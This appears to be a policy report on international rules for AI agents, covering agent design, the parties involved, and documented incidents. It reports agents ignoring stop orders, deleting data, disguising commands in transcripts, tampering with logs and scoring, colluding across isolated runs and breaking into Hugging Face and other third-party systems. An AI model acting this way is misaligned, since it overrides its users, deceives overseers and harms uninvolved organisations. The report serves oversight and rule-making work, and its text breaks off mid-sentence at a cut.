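# International rules for the conduct of AI agents: what binding regulation would need to cover

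## AI agents, the parties around them and the kinds of rule

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, over several steps, without a person directing each one. Agents now on sale browse the web, write and run code, send messages and spend money for their users. Some have acted against their instructions or intruded on other people's computer systems, and researchers and UN officials have called for binding international rules to replace AI companies' voluntary measures. Any such rule has to place a duty on someone, which is difficult with agents because a single task usually involves several organisations, often in several countries.

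### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot produces text, which usually causes harm only when a person acts on it, whereas an agent can cause harm directly. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) gives the example of a language model that can draft an email and an agent that can also send it. Both products may use the same model but differ in the software that engineers build around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this software "scaffolding".

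Scaffolding runs the model in a loop. It gives the model the user's instruction and a list of tools with a short description of each. The model returns either an answer or a request to use one of the tools with particular inputs, such as a flight search for a given date. The scaffolding carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. The loop continues until the model returns a final answer, the scaffolding reaches a limit on steps or cost, or somebody stops it.

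Stein sorts the tools into perception tools, which fetch data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or transferring money. Memory is a store of notes from earlier steps. The scaffolding feeds these back to the model so that it can continue a task involving more text than it can take in at once. Accounts let the tools act in someone's name. ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive, for example, only if the user has switched on a tool for it or handed over credentials.

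Permissions, which are largely a matter of configuration, determine which actions need a person's approval. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can work through many steps from a single prompt if the user sets it up to do so. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found wide variation. Some browser agents paused for approval only at risky steps such as logging in or paying. Perplexity's Comet browser gave users no easy way to step in once a task had begun.

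A safety test of the model therefore covers only part of the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models running as chatbots, and concludes that the prompts, tools and surroundings also need to be designed safely. According to Stein, the model determines how prone an agent is to go wrong, and the tools determine whether any harm results.

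Definitions of an agent still differ. Government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere ran a joint test, which UK AISI (Britain's AI Security Institute) has described, on systems that use a language model to reason through a problem, plan, use tools and carry out tasks. Staufer and colleagues set four conditions for entry to their index:

- **Autonomy:** the system does most of the work without continuous input from the user.
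- **Goal complexity:** it breaks a broad objective into smaller ones, which in practice meant at least three tool uses without step-by-step instructions.
- **Environmental interaction:** it can change things on a computer, beyond conversing.
- **Generality:** it copes with vague instructions and with new tasks.

The last condition suits a survey of leading products but would work badly in a law, because an agent that only moved cryptocurrency would fail it and could still empty an account. None of the four conditions requires an agent to have a mind. Staufer and colleagues say they use words such as "choose" and "pursue" as shorthand for computation, without attributing humanlike intentions to the software.

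### One booking, four parties

Suppose a woman in Lisbon tells an agent to book her a flight to Osaka and three nights in a small hotel in Kyoto. The developer has already trained the model, and the deployer has put the agent to work by giving it a browser and a computer to run on and setting its limits. One company can fill both roles, as OpenAI does with its personal agents, Dots. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* reported at their launch in September 2026 that each ran on the company's GPT-6 Astra model and had its own cloud computer. OpenAI has since begun sending different tasks to different models, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, so finding out which model made a booking may require checking the logs.

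The woman is the user. She gives the instruction and connects her email and airline accounts. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that Dots can sign in to websites through a password manager. A user who hands over a login takes on some of the deployer's role, because she now decides what the agent may open.

The agent searches, compares prices, opens the hotel's website and fills in the form. The hotel is a third party, meaning someone affected by the agent who did not build it, deploy it or give it instructions. It has no agreement with the developer or the deployer. Staufer and colleagues observe that websites in this position may have no way to negotiate terms with the company behind an agent or to check that it keeps them. Steele (2026) noted in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that some retailers and service providers have banned agents. If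 the agent searches the woman's inbox for her travel dates, it also handles messages from friends who never dealt with it, and they are third parties too.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the company's payment service, so far open only to US customers, requires a security check for every purchase and keeps the card details from the agent. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a fingerprint or a face scan. This safeguard covers only payment, which is the last step. By then the agent may have logged in to three sites and typed a passport number into one of them. OpenAI also expects users to delegate more of the purchase over time.

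In business software, the roles are divided among more companies. HubSpot, a US company that sells marketing and sales software, lets its customers assemble agents from templates, and those agents run on OpenAI's models. OpenAI is the developer, HubSpot supplies the platform, and a hotel chain that builds a booking agent on it is the deployer. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product of platform and customer in which neither side fully controls or sees what the other contributed. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) lists, among other unsettled questions, who should pay when such an agent causes a loss and under which country's law.

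The Kyoto booking can easily involve four countries. Suppose the agent floods the hotel's booking system with false reservations. The loss falls in Japan, where the hotel runs its website. The logs are in Ireland, in the data centre that houses the agent's computer. The engineers best able to explain the model's behaviour work for its developer in California, and the user who gave the instruction lives in Lisbon. A separate deployer could add a fifth country. Opera, for example, is a Norwegian company that offers a browser agent, and Staufer and colleagues found that only the leading AI companies and Chinese firms ran their own models.

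### How many agents are in use

Figures on use are patchy, and most come from companies with a commercial interest. In October 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the company's personal agent (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). That took about a month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings*. The pace is striking, though having an account is not the same as using it regularly. On December 2 OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to the $20 one. It also opened them that day to customers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. The 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week are potential agent users,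 but that figure doesn't show how many use agents now.

Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, reports in *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) that more than half the traffic reaching sites on its network is now automated, and that agents are the fastest-growing part. Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, reported a count by the security firm DataDome in which agent traffic rose 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026. Both firms sell tools for managing such traffic, so the upward trend is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

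Stein's evidence is more independent, though it predates Muse and Dots. Stein catalogued 177,436 publicly available agent tools and estimated their use from download counts, although a download does not prove that an agent ever ran the tool. The share of action tools rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Software work accounted for about 90% of the downloads, so travel bookings and shopping were then a small part of what agents did.

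### The kinds of rule

Five kinds of rule could apply to the Kyoto booking. They differ less in what they ask for than in who stands behind them.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | Its staff, and its customers through terms of use | Discipline or a closed account; the company can also rewrite the policy |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies, often with governments | Nobody in law | Criticism and lost reputation |
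| Technical standard | Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | Organisations that adopt it, or that must follow it under a contract or statute | A lost certificate or contract; a legal penalty only if a statute requires the standard |
| National statute | A legislature | People and organisations within its jurisdiction | Orders, fines, damages or prosecution |
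| Treaty | Governments, by negotiation | The states that join it | Claims or countermeasures by other states, sometimes a court case |

A rule for agents is binding when it creates a legal duty and some authority can find a breach and impose a consequence. Company policies are not binding in this sense, even when they are detailed. Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 agents and found references to a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for half of them. For ten, they found no such document. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote those frameworks and can amend them. When a company breaks a voluntary commitment, other signatories and the press can point to the broken promise. A consumer-protection authority might treat a false promise as deception, but the binding rule would then be the statute on deception.

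Technical standards are an intermediate case. Staufer and colleagues found that companies followed general business standards more often than they published AI safety frameworks, but several of those standards, including ISO 27001, deal with information security and have little bearing on whether an agent should make a purchase. Standards can also be ignored when no one enforces them. Websites have long used a file named robots.txt to list the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. Agents working for a user often ignore it, and Perplexity has defended the practice by arguing that its assistant works as a human assistant would. When Amazon objected that Perplexity's Comet did not identify itself as an agent, it threatened legal action rather than relying on a technical standard.

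International law does not directly bind companies, according to *AI Agents & Global Governance*, a policy paper from Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that brings together companies and civil-society organisations. Suppose governments negotiated a treaty requiring every AI developer to report certain incidents. A developer in California would not have to report anything just because the United States had signed. Each state would first have to ratify the treaty and then, in most cases, pass a statute or empower a regulator to demand reports. If the developer still did not report, an American authority would act against it under American law. In some countries a ratified treaty becomes domestic law at once, but a domestic court or regulator still has to apply it. The European Union is a special case because its member states created it by treaty, yet its regulations, such as the AI Act,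 bind companies directly.

If the United States ratified the treaty but never passed the statute, Japan's claim would be against the American government. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article by Partnership on AI staff, lists the options in such a dispute as an international court, countermeasures such as sanctions, or a decision of the UN Security Council, though political divisions often prevent the Council from acting. No central body enforces the result. Many international texts on AI, including the OECD's AI Principles and the G7's Hiroshima Code of Conduct, are only recommendations, so a state or company that disregards them breaks no law.

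A treaty's effect therefore depends heavily on which states join. American companies make 21 of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' survey and Chinese companies make five, so a treaty without those two countries would not bind the home governments of the companies behind 26 of them. Nearly all the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Use is more dispersed. Stein traced about half of tool downloads to the United States, a fifth to Western Europe and 5% to China, though the download site has mainly Western users and probably undercounts China. If Japan or Portugal wants to protect its hotels from foreign agents, it must either bring the United States and China into the treaty or apply its own law to companies abroad.

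## What agents have done outside their instructions

Most reports of agents breaking their instructions or intruding on other people's systems come from users, who post screenshots of released products that ignored an order or deleted a folder. These posts usually lack the full logs, so it is often hard to tell what went wrong. Companies and outside investigators have found the more serious cases by searching the logs of agents under test. In 2026 they found that agents had broken into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests.

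### Complaints from users

In laboratory experiments, AI models have sometimes hidden what they were doing from their overseers. Critics reply that experimenters often write scenarios that invite this behaviour. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, therefore looked for it in ordinary use. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that conflict with the intentions of a system's developer or deployer.

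The researchers searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deceit, disobedience or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. They found 3,391,950 posts, then used a cheap language model to remove the clearly irrelevant ones, with an instruction to keep anything doubtful. This left 183,420 posts. The researchers call these "transcripts" in the paper's abstract, but they are posts that passed a lenient filter and, according to the paper's glossary, "may or may not be credible".

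A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post with its images and scored it from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot of behaviour that looked misaligned or covert, and a scheming-related explanation had to be more plausible than an innocent one. About one in 200 posts, 895 in total, scored 5 or more. Shaffer Shane and colleagues then merged posts about the same event and removed experiments, which left 698 incidents.

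These incidents are labelled "scheming-related", a broader class than scheming. An agent that openly disobeys an order counts, even though it conceals nothing. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

The incident that scored 8 began when an agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a programming library with about 130 million downloads a month. After the project rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post accusing the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, of gatekeeping and prejudice. The agent's owner later shared its standing instructions, which did not explicitly call for such an attack.

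A more typical case involved OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents. A user had given an OpenClaw agent access to an email account, and it deleted or archived hundreds of messages while the user repeatedly told it to stop. In a third case, a user of Google's coding product Antigravity asked it to clear a cache, and it erased the user's whole D: drive, including years of photographs and client work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues attribute this to a misread instruction. The loss is the same whatever the cause, but the case is weak evidence of scheming.

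All three agents were released products. The data also include a few systems in internal use, such as Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon Web Services ran on its own infrastructure. Kiro deleted and recreated an environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Most of the harm in the collection was smaller or could be reversed by restoring backups. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that the worst losses are the hardest to attribute to scheming, because incompetence explains many of them equally well.

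### Why 698 incidents are not a rate

The method found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Statistical tests rule out chance as the explanation for the higher daily count, but they can't identify the cause.

Part of the increase comes from people complaining more. Between the same two months, posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Much of the increase remains unexplained, because the share of filtered posts that Opus scored at 5 or above also rose, from about 0.2% to 0.6%.

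Growth in the use of agents could account for the rest. OpenClaw came out during the study, as did Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.3-Codex and several other models built for agent work, and Stein's download counts show tools for taking action becoming more popular over an overlapping period. Suppose agents always failed once in every 10,000 tasks and users posted every failure. If people gave agents 650,000 tasks in the first month and 3.19 million in the last, the count would rise from 65 to 319 without any change in how agents behaved. Nobody outside the companies knows the real number of tasks. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they lack this denominator and cannot track how prone models are to scheme.

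A shift from chatbots to coding agents would probably also produce better evidence. A programmer whose agent deletes a database can take a screenshot of the command log, while someone who suspects a chatbot of lying often has no evidence.

The count also depends on who posts. X attracts technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, many of whom cannot share their employers' logs, while less technical users may not notice that anything odd has happened. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, and they are probably right. But the trend is still uncertain, because the share of incidents that people report may have changed over the five months. People are also more likely to post about dramatic failures than dull ones. And because the method relies on users noticing, it can only pick up scheming that agents failed to conceal.

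Classification errors affect the total more than the trend. To check the scoring, two human experts rated 52 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they agreed with each other at 0.70, and Opus agreed with their combined view at 0.77. This is a respectable result, but the sample was small and had been picked to include examples of each behaviour. In the full pool, only one post in 200 qualified, so even a tiny error rate would matter. If Opus had wrongly given a 5 to 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, about 370 of the 895 would be false, and a test on 52 posts could easily miss errors that rare. But at a constant error rate, the number of errors would have grown only as fast as the number of filtered posts, which is much too slow to produce a 4.9-fold rise.

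Some of the screenshots may be fake. Opus was instructed to give lower scores to anything that looked like a joke or promotion, and links to shared chats are much harder to forge, but many agent incidents are documented only in images.

The study is most convincing as proof that agents in ordinary use have ignored commands to stop, worked around restrictions and reported work they had not done. Even if half the 698 cases turned out to be mistaken, several hundred would remain. The count is of little use for measuring how often agents misbehave or whether they are getting worse.

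### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs the leading online repository of AI models and datasets. The fullest public overview is the *Thematic Brief on AI Agents*, published on 21 September by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly.

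The panel dates the wider episode from May to July 2026. During OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations, agents bypassed network restrictions and communicated across runs that the company meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. No person directed the individual steps. The panel drew its account from the two companies' disclosures, an outside investigation and wider research, and did not independently confirm the evidence.

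The outside investigation is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, nearly all from 7 to 13 July.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a string of data, the "flag", as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, because the weakness did not allow a break-in. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and on the evening of 8 July one of them started a message board on an internal system that all the agents could reach. More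 than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and about 1,200 had taken part by 13 July. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, that is at most 6% of the agents.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours of the first message, agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. Their written reasoning shows they assumed the scoring software would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they didn't simply submit it. OpenAI had built no such check, but hundreds of agents then spent days on schemes to get past the one they imagined, including altering the target software, tampering with logs and interfering with the scoring. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

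The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work on 11 July. About 700 agents joined, and by that afternoon roughly 60% of the material on the board was about the attack. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR does not know why so many runs ended at once.

The Decoder relayed OpenAI's early explanation that the agents had broken in to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR found that most were instead looking for information about how the scorer worked. It also found that some agents joined the attack after writing that it was outside their assigned tasks. These findings about motive come from chains of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. That text does not always reflect what drives a model's actions, so it is weaker evidence than the agents' messages and commands.

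Agents' attempts to conceal their actions were mostly crude. They worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and at least 7% of the transcripts contained examples. All the examples the investigators saw were small, easily noticed tests. Greenblatt says agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scoring software. Most of the activity came from an internal model, and about 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

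The damage is harder to establish than the behaviour. After one agent found an opening, hundreds used it to take data from Hugging Face and try to get deeper access. The terms that OpenAI and the investigators had agreed did not cover how far the agents got, so the public has only the two companies' accounts of that. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators also relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable.

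Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were the attackers and said so publicly on 21 July, ten days after the attack began. It has since admitted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. According to Greenblatt, the company has also disclosed that its agents were already using message boards of this kind during training in May, and that the intrusion into its own infrastructure continued after 13 July.

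People who accept these facts still disagree about what kind of failure they show. In the press release for the UN panel's brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026) that this presents a company's poor oversight as a technical mystery. The two sides disagree less than that title implies, since the panel also names neglected cybersecurity basics as the immediate lesson. OpenAI set impossible tasks and left a channel open between agents that it meant to isolate. Those failures gave the agents the opportunity to attack another company, but they don't explain why hundreds of agents did so.

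### A UN statistics site

In late September, UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) disclosed that OpenAI had notified it of a "rogue AI model" targeting its public statistics site. The agency counted more than 16,000 instances between April and June, according to Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026). UNCTAD said the activity had not compromised confidential information or disrupted the service.

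An outside researcher had independently reached a similar figure. In *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields*, H-J (2026) counted about 16,500 scans from 13 April to 19 June and judged it "highly likely" that OpenAI's agents ran them, partly because the same internet addresses had appeared in earlier activity that OpenAI confirmed was its own. OpenAI's notice to the agency strengthens that attribution.

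H-J thinks that the agents were probably trying to fetch figures on subjects such as food trade, and that some of them got past the site's restrictions. If so, they used a harmful method for a harmless purpose, though the damage appears slight. The phrase "rogue AI model" could refer to a released product, a system in internal use or one under test.

The figure of 16,000 counts individual scans, and an agent can make hundreds of them while looking for a single table. Under the method that Shaffer Shane and colleagues used on X, the whole episode would count as one incident at most.

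### Anthropic's tests and the Philadelphia tip

The Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to search its own records. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the company had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model, Claude, could have obtained internet access. In three of them, Claude had reached the open internet and compromised real infrastructure.

A fourth case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It was found in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four cases to hacking tests built by one outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The models were being tested without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released versions.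 An agent that attacks what its instructions describe as a practice target differs from one whose own reasoning notes that the target is out of bounds, although the computer's owner suffers the same intrusion.

On 9 October, Anthropic published a second batch of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that was meant to require a token or a fee, and got round the limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the earlier intrusions. Outsiders will find that assessment hard to check because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at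 their request.

These cases came up during ordinary work such as web research, data collection and form-filling. A Korean summary for software developers, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), explains that Anthropic classes most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude could not finish a task as set and worked around the obstacle when it should have stopped. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have prevented some failures, but accepts that real users give vague instructions every day. It has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has checked its security and monitoring.

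One of the affected organisations made its incident public. In a test Anthropic was running on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a released model, had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reported that Claude filled in the page's form, indicating that it might have information about a killing listed on the site.

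The tip never reached a detective because a filter marked it as spam, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, which was 81 days after the event.

Claude may not have disobeyed anyone here. Its job was to make up tasks and carry them out on live websites, and filling in a form is a natural task to make up. But Anthropic lists submitting sensitive forms among the things Claude should not have done, and the police department had not agreed to any of it.

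### How often and how serious

Anthropic's first search provides the closest thing to a rate, with three intrusions in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. But that figure reflects a specific fault in one set of tests, and it would have been zero if the partner had sealed those tests properly. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude itself then read more closely, finding no further cases as severe. This is reassuring about intrusions on the same scale, but it is weak evidence about lesser misconduct, and the first search had already missed a case.

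Some companies also monitor their agents in use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the safety document that Anthropic issued for its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that monitoring found the model getting round a restriction in fewer than one in 10,000 completions (outputs from the model), and clear dishonesty in fewer than one in 500,000. The posts on X cannot provide such rates, but the rates depend on what the monitoring can detect. Even a low rate can mean many incidents. At one in 10,000, a service producing 100 million completions a day would have 10,000 cases daily.

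Rates can be far higher in tests. In one set of trials, the same model acted destructively 18 to 25% of the time when testers wrote the opening of its response. These trials measured a different behaviour under conditions meant to provoke it, so neither figure shows that the other is wrong.

Several of the known cases were months old when they became public, so their dates do not show that agents suddenly got worse in the summer of 2026.

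| Case | Status of the system | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth intrusion found | Under test | January 2026 | 9 September |
| Anthropic, first three found | Under test | From April | 30 July |
| UNCTAD statistics site | Unclear | 13 April to 19 June | Late September |
| Hugging Face | Under test | Attack began 11 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role 21 July |
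| Philadelphia police site | Released model, under test | 18 July | 9 October |

Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call the July break-in the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party's systems from start to finish without human direction. Anthropic's models had got into outside systems as early as January, but its staff found those cases only after the events at Hugging Face prompted them to look. A developer may therefore have reported no incidents because its agents behaved well or because it hasn't searched for any. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

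The confirmed harm so far is mostly lost data, outages and unauthorised access. The most serious allegation in Shaffer Shane and colleagues' collection is a lawsuit linking a chatbot to a murder-suicide. It concerns what the chatbot wrote to a vulnerable person, not anything it did through tools. The UN panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of human control is or when one might happen, but it cautions that stopping the agents in July does not prove that people could stop more capable ones.

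The worst intrusions also happened under conditions unlike everyday use. Anthropic's test models lacked the safeguards of its released products, and the agents at OpenAI had been assigned to hack, so their conduct may overstate what a shopping agent would do. It may also understate the harm a shopping agent could cause, because that agent has access to a real person's email and payment accounts, and millions of copies may be running at once. The more immediate problem for anyone drafting rules is that a rule limited to products on the market would have covered none of the confirmed break-ins in the table, since all of them happened before or outside any sale to a customer.

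## What the calls for international rules ask for

Since September 2025, researchers, UN officials and a Canadian minister have made seven proposals for international rules or institutions that would affect AI agents. Only the Global Call for AI Red Lines has a binding treaty as its stated goal. UNCTAD and a group of about 400 scientists want incident reporting to be compulsory, though the scientists do not say who would require it. The other proposals call for urgent action, monitoring, a general agreement or a new international body, and do not specify what would happen to a company that ignored them.

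### Prohibitions and a treaty

The Global Call for AI Red Lines came out in September 2025, before any of the known break-ins. According to Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* (2025), more than 200 scientists and political leaders signed it. They included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. Former presidents and ministers from Italy, Colombia, Ireland, Taiwan, Argentina and Greece also backed it. Some signatories had ties to Baidu, Anthropic, xAI or Google DeepMind. Elon Musk, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Anthropic head Dario Amodei had supported earlier appeals about AI risk but did not endorse this one.

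A red line prohibits either a way people use AI or a way an AI system behaves. The signatories' examples of prohibited uses include launching nuclear weapons, conducting mass surveillance and impersonating people. Their examples of prohibited behaviour include developing chemical weapons and self-replicating without human oversight.

For AI agents, bans on behaviour matter more than bans on uses. A ban on a use targets the person who gives the instruction, and nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. A ban on self-replication would apply whether or not anyone had told the agent to copy itself, although the law would still have to specify which company is responsible for a breach.

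The signatories want the lines to be "clear and verifiable", so that someone outside the company could check whether a system had crossed one. They also reserve these lines for "universally unacceptable risks", which is a high threshold. The agent that erased a user's D: drive and the one that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police would both fall far below that threshold. A treaty of this kind could prevent some catastrophes, but most of the misconduct that users and third parties have experienced so far would need other rules.

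Datamation describes the call as a roadmap with little detail on concrete measures. Governments could define the red lines, scientists could develop standards for verifying them, and global forums could endorse the result by the end of 2026, after which negotiations might lead to a treaty. The deadline therefore applied to a legally unenforceable political agreement, and the treaty had no date.

### Monitoring and compulsory reports

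After the March 2026 study of scheming-related posts on X, researchers asked for international monitoring of AI models. In that study, Shaffer Shane and colleagues could not tell whether agents were behaving worse or were just more widely used, because they had no figures on how many tasks agents perform. A monitoring body could collect those figures from AI companies. It would also need the companies' internal logs, because the most serious intrusions came to light there and not on social media. But monitoring does not prohibit anything, and a company could refuse to hand over the data unless a law obliged it to.

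Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, made a broader appeal on 14 September 2026 in a letter to governments and AI developers, which he shared with the press. He called for urgent action to rein in a technology that he said posed "unprecedented risks", according to CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). The appeal was directed at "frontier" companies, which build the most advanced systems. Türk can't legislate. Governments could respond to his letter by passing laws, but companies could only make more voluntary commitments.

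UNCTAD, a third party affected by the activity on its statistics site, has called for mandatory reporting. A website's operator can see unusual traffic but often can't tell whose agent sent it or what the agent was trying to do. The developer may have logs that show both. A reporting duty would require the developer to share what it knew. UNCTAD has no authority over AI companies, so creating that duty would take a statute, or a treaty followed by statutes.

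### Keeping hacking-capable models off the internet

The scientists' proposal is the most detailed about what companies should do. They published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) on 13 October, and its website lists 420 signatories. The signatories come from 34 countries, according to Reuters's *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Hinton and Bengio signed, as did many computer security specialists, including Dan Boneh of Stanford and David Basin of ETH Zurich. Haixin Duan of Tsinghua University in Beijing also signed. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed, said the drafters had consulted people in both AI and security, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026).

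The signatories accept that the break-ins can be read as failures of either alignment or ordinary cybersecurity. They want better alignment, so that models behave more predictably, and stronger sandboxes, which are closed environments where software can run without affecting anything outside. This is a sensible basis for a rule, because a regulator could require better containment without first settling why hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face.

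Their first recommendation is that organisations developing, deploying or testing "cyber-capable" models immediately adopt "high-assurance containment systems", starting by airgapping such models (disconnecting them from the internet) by default.

An airgap is stricter than the measures that failed in 2026. OpenAI's agents got round restrictions on a network connection, and Anthropic's testing partner left a connection open by mistake. If the computers had been physically unable to reach the internet, neither failure would have exposed another organisation's systems. But an airgap would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from conspiring with one another, since their message board was on an internal system. A containment standard would also have to isolate agents from one another inside the test environment.

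Airgapping also prevents a model from doing live web research and limits what its developer can learn about how it will behave on real websites. The scientists therefore treat it as a starting point. For models with internet access, they want developers to weigh the range of actions a containment system permits against their limited ability to predict what the model will do. For example, a developer might let a poorly understood model read pages from an approved list but not submit forms, then relax the limits as evidence accumulated. The scientists call finding the right balance a significant challenge and do not claim to have solved it.

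The letter's recommendations concern models under development and testing more than released products. They partly cover released agents, because they mention organisations "deploying" models and extend the principle of limiting actions to every model with internet access. But cutting a shopping agent off from the internet would stop it from working, and the incidents that prompted the letter were failures of test environments. The letter's emphasis suits the confirmed break-ins, all of which happened during testing, better than it suits everyday failures. For example, the OpenClaw agent that deleted hundreds of emails had not escaped from anything, because its user had given it access to the account.

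The letter also leaves its key terms undefined. It sets no threshold for "cyber-capable", so a drafter would have to supply one, perhaps a minimum score on a set of hacking tasks. The definitions would affect whether a rule covers incidents like the Philadelphia case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 needed no hacking skill to send a false tip through a form on the police site. The tip would probably not count as a containment failure, because Anthropic had deliberately given the model live access to the web, even though the model was under test and the tip reached an organisation that had not agreed to take part.

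### The proposed international bodies

The scientists' other two recommendations concern an international body, to be set up in consultation with governments and experts in AI and cybersecurity. The body would standardise best practice for alignment and for containment that allows more outside access than an airgap, and it would record and track containment failures. Companies "must" report security incidents involving such failures to the body, and the reports must eventually become public. The signatories give learning and accountability as the reasons.

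A registry like this would let developers learn from each other's mistakes. Anthropic searched its own records only after the Hugging Face break-in became news. A registry entry describing the first such failure could have prompted other companies to search sooner. The word "eventually" lets the body withhold details while an affected organisation repairs the weakness that an agent exploited. But the letter doesn't set a maximum delay, so a company could argue for years that publication was premature.

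The letter's recommendations give the body no power to inspect a company, order changes or impose a fine. The scientists describe reporting as compulsory but do not identify the authority that would create the duty or punish a breach, so the proposal falls short of a binding rule. Press coverage made the body sound more powerful. Reuters said in its headline that it would enforce safety standards, and BetaKit called it a regulator in its own.

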